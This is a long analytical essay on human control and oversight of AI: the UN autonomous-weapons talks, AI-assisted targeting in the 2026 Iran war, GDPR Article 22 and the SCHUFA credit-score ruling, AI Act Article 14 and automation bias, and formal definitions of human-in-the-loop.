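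They defend the default by arguing that nobody knows well enough how autonomous weapons will behave in war, so the burden should fall on those who want less control. That seems reasonable for new weapons. It is harder on users of weapons with a long record, who would have to wait for an agreement among states that have struggled to reach any.

The United States uses a different standard. Its 2012 directive, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the US government argued that an operator can control a weapon while exercising little judgment over its use. For example, an operator may control every aspect of a weapon but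 press the button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. Automation can also help people carry out their intentions, as when a guided bomb lands closer to its target than an unguided one would.

The example of the button is a good one, but Roff and Moyes used almost the same example to argue for *meaningful* control. It is an argument against control without understanding, which hardly anyone defends. The American standard differs in that it can be satisfied before launch. It does not generally require that anyone be able to influence the weapon afterwards, and the Pentagon itself decides which level is appropriate.

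### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgment"

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

"Meaningful human control" was dropped under this procedure. The working draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines the campaigners' word, "control", with the American one, "judgement", and "context-appropriate" is a concession to the American argument that no single level of control suits every weapon. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), delegates were still debating what the phrase meant that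 September.

The draft was more specific about how states should ensure such control. It said they should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human. People should be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Because of the "and/or", a munition that destroys itself after an hour would meet this last requirement even if nobody could deactivate it sooner.

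From 31 August to 4 September 2026, the experts met for the last time under their mandate. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had by then reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment". In the older wording "human" naturally applies to both nouns, but the new wording does not require the control to be human. Israel welcomed the change, having objected that the old wording might suggest "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military needs, and that the essential thing is human judgment in applying the law. Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because it read the text as making clear that humans exercise the control.

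The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September. Presenting it the following week, In den Bosch described a requirement to ensure compliance with the law and a specification of how "such control and human judgment is exercised", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. So the phrase no longer includes "meaningful" or "context-appropriate".

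Several other things disappeared on the way:

- **Making and selling the weapons.** The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. In den Bosch removed the paragraph in the last week. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, he explained in another United Nations transcript, while "should" might have weakened duties that already exist. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss.
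- **"Regardless of the technology used".** The December draft said that the law of war applies in this way. The United Nations transcript of an earlier meeting that week gives the American objection, which is that some rules do depend on the technology, such as those for mines and incendiary weapons. The chair took the words out.
- **The number of engagements.** The proposals before delegates that week no longer mentioned it. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it back because it says something concrete about how much a weapon may do after one human decision.
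- **Functional integration.** Earlier drafts defined an autonomous weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and other components. The final one speaks of components "operating together", which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) considers looser, since it might cover a sensor or a data-processing program that merely happens to feed a weapon.

The American objection to "regardless of the technology used" is mostly a legal correction. Losing the paragraph on manufacture and transfer matters more, because that paragraph would have applied long before anyone had to control a weapon on a battlefield. Austria told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that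 the report did not reflect all the progress the experts had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Is it enough to decide beforehand?

The sharpest disagreement of the final week was over a proposal that people should be able to "give effect to" their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. In air defence, it said, no person can intervene meaningfully while the system is dealing with missiles that arrive within seconds. Israel added that people can exercise judgment through design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. Canada thought that the necessary actions could come before or during an attack and that control could be direct or indirect, depending on the circumstances.

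Bangladesh worried that the word "indirectly" might let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". New Zealand wanted a commander's duty to continue after determining that an attack is lawful, so that compliance carried through into action.

Singapore's example is a stronger objection to a rule that someone must approve every shot than to the proposal it was meant to answer. An air-defence system may need only seconds for an interception, but it is switched on for hours or days. An operator who cannot veto an individual shot can still turn the system off when a passenger plane enters the area. The phrase "throughout the operation" could require only this ability, which many militaries would want anyway.

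If the ICRC is right that the law is concerned with effects, then whether prior control is enough depends on how well users can foresee and limit the weapon's effects from activation until it stops. Pakistan explained that a commander can judge those effects in advance only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that the judgment is useful only if the weapon then reliably behaves that way. Investigators must also be able to trace and explain what the weapon did, or they cannot hold anyone accountable. The December 2025 draft did not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. The chair restored the four terms during 2026 over objections from Russia, which said it did not understand what they meant or how anyone would apply them in practice.

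On this view, being able to abort an attack after activating the weapon matters most when planners can least predict what the weapon will encounter. A commander could control an anti-missile system on a ship in open water by setting it up properly and choosing when to turn it on. But even careful planning would not give the commander control over a munition that searches a city for vehicles for a day, because the staff cannot know who will be driving there in the evening.

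Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if forecasts were good and the weapons hit only lawful targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a moral agent to decide when lives are at stake, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Someone who shares their objection could accept prior control as sufficient for a weapon that attacks radars but not for one that attacks soldiers.

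### When a person formally decides

Most of this debate is about weapons that attack by themselves. The experts' report describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A decision-support system usually wouldn't fit that description because a person approves each target, but that approval can be as meaningless as the button-pressing that worried Roff and Moyes.

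US military staff use Maven, a decision-support system supplied by the company Palantir, to find and select targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

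The cause is much less certain. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

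A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer than that on each target. Many teams may have worked at once, and analysts may have checked some of the targets long before the war. To know whether the people who approved the strikes controlled them, one would need to know how much time each person had per target, what they saw, how often they rejected a target and what happened when they did.

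The explanations in the press would also point to different failures. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer could have had a whole afternoon to decide and an unquestioned right to refuse, and still have approved the strike. The officer would have lacked adequate information about the target area, the first item on Article 36's 2013 list. If people ignored warnings, somebody had the information but it did not change the decision. If staff trusted the program too readily, the cause would be closer to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence. Palantir's denial is compatible with the first two explanations, since a program can work as designed even when its data is old or people ignore warnings.

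A human may have made the final decision on the Minab strike, but that would leave open whether anyone had meaningful control over it. This also reveals a gap in the UN text. A state that puts a person in front of an approve button can argue that its system is not an autonomous weapon and that the special rules on control do not apply, although the ordinary law of war still would. EJIL: Talk! notes that the definition depends on what a system is *capable* of, which might cover some networks of sensors and software that people normally supervise. The experts' report does not settle how far the definition extends.

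### Can a phrase like this bind anyone?

In November 2026 the treaty's members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. They gave the experts another two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, rather than using the experts' report as the basis for negotiating a treaty. JURIST reported that the members will decide whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons.

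Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A few days earlier, in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it was still asking states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", a phrase diplomats had long since removed from their draft.

Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, calls all 98 supporters, while JURIST describes them as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, they are a large majority of its 128 members, but that was not enough because the convention works by consensus. The General Assembly does not need consensus, but its resolutions on the subject do not bind states. Resolution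 80/57, from 2025, reaffirms the existing rule that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war.

Even a binding protocol would need definite terms, and sceptics doubt that a phrase about human control is definite enough. A government could sign the protocol, decide for itself what counts as control and carry on as before. In the final week of the expert talks, Panama replied that human control is neither new nor vague, since states have discussed it in depth for more than ten years. That is not very persuasive by itself, because states can discuss an idea for years and still leave it vague.

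A better reply, from UNIDIR, is that the law of war already relies on undefined terms. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive" in relation to the military advantage, without giving a number. Armies train officers to apply that rule, and lawyers advise commanders on it. Other law also uses undefined terms, such as the "reasonable care" drivers have to take, and no statute lists everything this involves. An exact rule, such as a thirty-minute limit for every autonomous weapon, would be too strict for a minefield at sea and too lax for a city street.

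However, "reasonable care" got its meaning from thousands of court decisions. Courts rarely rule on whether an attack was excessive, and they would probably rule even less often on whether a commander had enough control over a weapon. Each military would mostly interpret the standard for itself, so the standard would constrain it only as much as it wanted. Russia openly supports giving states this discretion. It told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance with the law, and that states should decide on its "specific forms and methods".

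The concrete measures therefore matter more than the phrase. An inspector or a court could check whether a weapon had limits on its area and duration of use, even if they disagreed about what "control" means. The ICRC said that every autonomous weapon requires all the measures in the draft, although the details will vary, and that these measures are already a minimum. Canada did not believe that the measures are existing obligations or that a state has to apply all of them together. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make safeguards optional.

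In den Bosch remarked during the talks that "verbs are something of a headache", and the experts will face the same problem in 2027. An instrument that says states "must" limit where and for how long a weapon operates could restrict them even if the phrase about control at the top of the text is vague. A better phrase would not help much if the instrument says only that states "can" set those limits.

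## Effective human oversight and what the law requires

Laws on civilian uses of AI mostly require human oversight and barely address control. Oversight is a task an organisation gives a person, while control is a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines, rules and surroundings. Either can exist without the other. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, the automated shuttle in its own lane could be under control with no overseer, while Poland's client advisors were overseers with little control.

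A law can require an employer to appoint an overseer, and an inspector can check that the overseer exists, but it is harder to tell whether the overseer does any good. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They call an overseer effective if that person has the power to intervene, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

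### What an overseer needs

Suppose a university uses a program to rank applicants and appoints Maria to catch unfair rankings. The program marks down applicants from small rural schools because few of the university's past students went to one. Maria could fail to help these applicants in four ways.

Oversight fails when the overseer has no power to change the outcome. Maria spots the pattern and moves the applicants up, but the admissions committee works from the original list and never opens hers. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option". A stop button that doesn't work is another example.

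The committee would accept Maria's changes, but she lacks the understanding to oversee the program. Her screen shows only names and final scores, so she cannot see that the rural applicants have anything in common. She needs enough knowledge of the program to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it, though that knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.

**No self-control.** Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Maria knows which rankings to change and wants to change them, but she has been awake for thirty hours and keeps falling asleep at her desk. Sterz and colleagues also describe someone who oversees a fleet of automated vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. That overseer soon lacks understanding too, because people who aren't paying attention don't notice danger.

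Maria has **the wrong intentions** if she could correct the rankings but doesn't want to. The paper's example is a racist overseer who overrides the program when it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary conflicts of interest can have a similar but milder effect. A personnel manager who has to prevent unfairness has a reason to leave the list alone if her boss wants only the candidates with the highest scores.

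Sterz and colleagues argue that power, understanding and self-control together make people morally responsible for what they do or fail to do. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The racist overseer is fully responsible but ineffective. In the other three cases, Maria is not morally responsible for the unfair rankings, even if her job description says she is.

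The conditions can also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a crash than participants who had a choice. These were people's impressions of their own role, but they suggest that an employer who takes away an overseer's real options may also weaken the overseer's sense of understanding the situation.

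Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, from training to time pressure. Training could help with all four conditions. Accountability can help or hinder. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they have to file a report every time they override the program, they may let a bad result through to avoid filing one.

### Are the four conditions enough?

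According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets all four conditions is effective. But Maria could have everything she needs and still make an honest mistake. She could also have the power to correct any ranking but too little time to correct all the ones that need it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. By this standard, Maria might meet all four conditions and still be ineffective.

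Sterz and colleagues could reply that Maria didn't really meet their conditions. Their definitions require "sufficient" knowledge and a "sufficient" causal connection, and they deliberately let the context determine how much that is. If Maria had too little time, her power was insufficient. This reply saves the definition but makes it less informative, because anyone could explain any failure afterwards by saying that something was insufficient. The conditions are more useful as a guide to what to look for. An inspector who finds that nobody reads Maria's list already knows that the arrangement is defective.

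### Nine jobs for a human

Reducing risk is not the only reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adapt general results to particular situations |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision |
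| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people whom the decision affects |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has done something about a concern |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

One person may have several of these roles and be good at only some of them. A bank employee might meet with each rejected applicant, listen to their story and explain the program's reasons. Applicants learn why the bank refused them and may feel respected, but if the employee cannot change the result, the program's errors remain. An analyst at another bank might correct hundreds of scores a week without ever speaking to an applicant. This prevents more harm, but applicants get no explanation and no chance to be heard.

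Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to state which role they intend the human to play, because the role determines what counts as success. If the purpose was to have someone to blame, the operator in the Uber test car in Arizona would count as a success. The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues best suit the corrective and resilience roles, since other roles may not require all four. For example, an employee can explain a decision well without any power to change it, and a person whose job is to slow things down may not need to understand the system at all.

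Crootof and colleagues also describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker notices, for example, that a program is bad at handling unusual cases, remembers that people are good at it, and adds a person. But people who handle unusual cases well on their own may do badly when they have to find them among thousands of a program's results. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the combined system of human and machine. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done this successfully, and the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as a bad example.

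### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

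Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could have an employee click "confirm" on each result and argue that the article no longer applies. EU guidance from 2018 already required "meaningful" oversight to rule this out. But the best-known case on Article 22, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a different division of labour.

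SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

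The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw that the law would have a gap if only the lender counted as making a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender would have to explain it but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also noted that the score normally determined whether the lender offered a contract and on what terms.

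The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The National Law Review reports that the court rejected the argument of the credit agency SCHUFA that only the user of the score makes a decision. *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, by the lawyer Ruth Boardman, points out that both the credit agency and the lender must therefore comply.

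Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, read the case differently, treating the bank as the human in SCHUFA's loop. The bank was supposed to use the score as one input to its own decision, but in practice it passed the result on. This reduced its role to what they call "trivial monitoring", in which a person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. On this reading, the court held that a decision is still solely automated if the human in the loop contributes nothing meaningful.

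That principle is sensible, but the court's reasoning was slightly different. It treated SCHUFA's automated scoring, one step before the bank's involvement, as the automated decision, so it didn't need to find that the bank's staff were passive. It used the bank's reliance on the score to show that the score had a serious effect on OQ.

The difference would matter if a conscientious loan officer studied each file, concluded that the score was the best evidence available and followed it nearly every time. On Chiodo and colleagues' reading, she would be making a real contribution, so the decision would not be solely automated. But under the court's reasoning, SCHUFA would probably have made an automated decision, however careful she was, because she drew strongly on its score.

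Chiodo and colleagues suggest that SCHUFA could have avoided the problem by having its program request input from the bank during the calculation, such as whether an applicant's postcode is relevant or what to use instead of a missing credit history. This could also work under the court's reasoning, because a score that really depends on human answers is not produced by a machine alone. But a bank with thousands of applicants would be tempted to give the same answers every time, and the program would then be deciding by itself again.

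Chiodo and colleagues also write that SCHUFA violated the GDPR, but the CJEU did not find a violation. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception for credit scoring, although that court had already expressed serious doubts about the German provision.

### Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which define "solely". A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

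The Act doesn't specify how much involvement is meaningful. Chiodo and colleagues cite guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, that a person should weigh up and interpret the machine's output before applying it to anyone. The Polish advisors might have failed this test, since many had no time to weigh up the output. The conscientious loan officer would probably pass, although her reliance on a profile would count against her. SCHUFA does not bind British courts, and the British test focuses more on what the human did than on how strongly the outcome depended on a score.

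Failing the test also has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. The new articles keep strict limits on solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. They generally allow other significant decisions to be solely automated if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

The Act also lets ministers declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. This could give businesses certainty. It could also let a minister call human involvement meaningful when the person has no real influence, which is close to the stipulated control that Abbink and colleagues reject.

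### The AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by requiring companies to make human oversight effective. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The European Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Sterz and colleagues treat "effectively" as the standard that the rest of the article has to meet.

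Under **paragraph 2**, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight is especially important for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, have been met.

**Paragraph 3** requires oversight to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a warning display, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both.

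**Paragraph 4** lists what the system and its instructions must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues compare the list with their own conditions:

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour | Understanding |
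| (b) | Remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much ("automation bias") | Understanding and self-control |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Understanding |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power and self-control |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Power and self-control |

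The list includes almost nothing about the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues note that the law regulates what people do, and that the threat of fines gives companies a reason to comply. But fining Maria's university might not change the mind of an overseer who dislikes certain applicants. The list also leaves out the system's input. An overseer who can interpret a credit score perfectly may still miss that it is based on someone else's debts.

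Paragraph 5 sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as a program that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception might remove the safeguard where people need it most.

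Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

None of these duties applies yet. Providers and deployers in most high-risk fields were supposed to comply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates.

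Even then, the Act will cover only part of what people commonly mean by oversight, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out at a 2025 seminar (reported in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). Article 14 covers people who can intervene while a system is in use. It does not cover reviews after a complaint, and the Act does not require people who use AI privately at home to oversee it. She also asked what should happen with products such as smart toys, which may have no deployer.

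### Can the law make people aware of their own bias?

According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, clause (b) seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They think it misplaces the duty. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the provider controls only some of the bias's causes, mainly the system's design and instructions. The deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles in a day, how much training they get and whether anyone holds them accountable. A provider could show a clear warning on every screen and still have no influence over an office that expects a decision every thirty seconds.

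Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the two articles together. On their reading, deployers should also have to counter automation bias as far as they control its causes, because overseers need the "necessary" training and support and the legislator thought the bias important enough to name. This is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so deployers can't be sure they have this duty until a court confirms it.

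Awareness may be the wrong goal. A lighter workload can make overseers less likely to follow a wrong recommendation without making them more aware of their bias. A provider might also treat clause (b) as merely a duty to notify and do no more than add a paragraph to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not be enough because paragraph 1 requires *effective* oversight.

The Act also mentions only one kind of mistake, relying too much on a system's output. People sometimes distrust a program even when it is more accurate than they are (algorithm aversion). A provider worried about clause (b) might design a system that encourages overseers to reject its output too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislator may have accepted this on purpose, preferring human mistakes to a shift of power to machines. Job applicants might object to that preference, since an overseer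 could wrongly reject someone the system was right to recommend.

The clause would be hard to enforce. Nobody can tell from a single decision whether the overseer was biased or just agreed with the machine, and re-creating the situation in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or check time stamps for decisions made suspiciously fast.

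A court would also have to know what the right decision was to show that bias led to a wrong one. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider tells its customers that selection rates are fair if every group's rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the program selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably see no evidence of unfairness in such small numbers. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics, so a judge might use a different standard from either of them.

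They also find a gap in the definition of "high-risk". Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide for itself that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A program that checks a teacher's finished marking for odd grades might qualify for this exemption. If the teacher then changes the grades because the program flagged them, the program has influenced the outcome, but Article 14 does not apply. The gap is limited because systems that profile people cannot use the exemption.

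Complying with the AI Act does not settle the GDPR question either. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that even if a bank and its supplier met every requirement of Articles 14 and 26, the credit score could still be an automated decision under SCHUFA. The overseer's awareness of automation bias doesn't change how strongly the loan decision depends on the score.

Their main proposal is that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to update their measures as psychologists learn more. That would be better than writing one method into law, but a small company may struggle to determine the state of research when psychologists disagree.

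### Checklists and experiments

Inspectors will eventually have to decide whether a given oversight arrangement complies with the law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches.

A checklist is one quick way to assess human oversight. In an afternoon, an auditor can check whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. But a company can satisfy every item while its overseers approve everything. The list could also be extended indefinitely, for example with the longest permissible shift or the skills an overseer needs.

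The expensive approach is to test the overseers. Researchers would watch them monitor the system for a set time and record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and choose correctly which outputs to override. This measures what the law is supposed to achieve, but it requires people who know how to run such studies. A result from a hospital may not hold in a bank, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test when the software or the staff changes.

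Even a well-designed experiment needs a standard for passing. Suppose a tester gives two overseers the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The first overseer catches 45 of the errors but also overturns 300 sound recommendations. The second catches 30 and overturns 10 sound ones. If the tester counts only missed errors, the first overseer does better, with 5 against 20. If all wrong decisions count equally, the second does better, with 30 against 305, and the program alone would have made 50. Both overseers would pass the checklist. Article 14 doesn't say how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, and the answer would depend on whether the program was looking for tumours or screening job applicants.

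Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by using a checklist and running an experiment where it leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its choice was the best available. The same uncertainty could deter small firms from using AI even where it would be safe. A combined approach seems sensible, provided that a perfect checklist score doesn't by itself excuse a company from testing, since the arrangements that look best on paper may otherwise go untested.

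### More than one overseer

The seminar where Lauber-Rönsberg spoke was held at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, in the summer of 2025. Its main result was the framework that Gaube and colleagues published the following year. The framework separates the task that people and AI carry out from the oversight of that task, and covers who does what in each.

One of their examples is a hospital program that looks for bleeding in head scans. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

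- **Real-time oversight** deals with single results before they cause harm. A radiologist sees that the program has missed a bleed and corrects the report.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns. A safety officer watches the program's performance over weeks and asks for retraining if it gets worse.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer might use patient reports to insist on retraining.

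Different people often need to do these jobs because each job requires different information. If the program starts to miss bleeds after the hospital buys a new scanner, each radiologist may see one miss a month and attribute it to chance. Only someone with everyone's results can see the pattern. The same is true of discrimination, which seldom shows in a single decision. Article 14 gives little guidance on how to divide the work, and a company that reads it as requiring one attentive person with a stop button could overlook failures that emerge slowly.

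In each kind of oversight, people go through the same loop of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do, intervening, and watching what happens. Gaube and colleagues break this down into questions an employer can answer. Is the right information available? Can the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly? Can the overseer act, and is there an intervention that would work in this situation? A radiologist may have the authority to reject a result but not to take the program out of service, and so needs a way to alert someone who can.

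The framework also sets out three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person finds errors and overrides them. At the highest, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to accept good results as well as correct bad ones. The first overseer in the test with 1,000 recommendations was good at finding errors but far from this highest level.

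Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This showed that the template is usable and can expose weaknesses on paper, but it did not measure whether using it prevents more harm. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The AI Act's requirement that two people separately verify a biometric identification match could create the same difficulty, because each may check less carefully than they would alone if they know the other will check too.

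## Three degrees of human involvement

Two banks could truthfully tell an inspector that an employee takes part in every loan decision, even if one bank's employee only clicks "confirm" and the other's answers questions that change the result. Chiodo and colleagues, who used this difference in their reading of the SCHUFA case, wanted to define it precisely enough that a company could not satisfy the definition in name only. They took their definitions from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve, and presented the work in April 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

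### A program that stops to ask

An ordinary program computes its output from its input alone. An oracle machine is a program that can also pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer. Mathematicians mostly use the idea to study problems that no program can solve, by asking what a program could do if it were given the answers to one of them.

In Chiodo and colleagues' scheme, the oracle is a person who answers the program's questions. The developer decides when the program asks and what it does with each possible answer. Calling the person an oracle means only that the developer cannot predict the answers and has to write a program that acts on any reasonable one. If the developer could predict them, they could be built into the program and the person left out. The term doesn't imply that people are wise or even consistent. They may answer differently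 when they are tired, and several people may share the role.

### Which questions count

The possible runs of such a program form a tree, which branches wherever different answers would send the program down different paths. Each path ends in an output. A question is a "real query" if the answer changes which outputs remain possible. If a loan program grants the loan regardless of how an employee answers a question about the applicant's job security, that question is not a real query.

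The person can also reply to any question with a stop symbol, "!", which ends the run with no output. Stopping does not count as an output in determining whether a query is real.

These definitions give three setups, each with a counterpart in mathematics:

- **Trivial monitoring.** The program may ask questions, but none is a real query. The person can only let it proceed or stop it. The program computes a *total function*, which means that it has an output for every input without the oracle's help.
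- **Endpoint action.** The program makes exactly one real query, and the answer is the output. This is a *many-one reduction*. The program turns the original problem into a single question and passes on the answer unchanged.
- **Involved interaction.** The program makes more than one real query, with no number fixed in advance. This is a *Turing reduction*. The program can use one answer to choose the next question and can do further work on the answers.

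Suppose an oracle can only determine whether a number is even, and a program has to find out whether 7 is odd. With a Turing reduction, the program can query the oracle about 7 and reverse the answer. With a many-one reduction, it has to use the oracle's answer unchanged, so it queries 8 instead. Both methods work here, but for some problems only the Turing reduction does.

The example also shows that the three setups do not cover every case. A program that asks one real question and then does anything further, even just reversing the answer, fits none of them exactly. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately left out such intermediate cases to concentrate on the simplest and most complicated ways a person can affect a computation.

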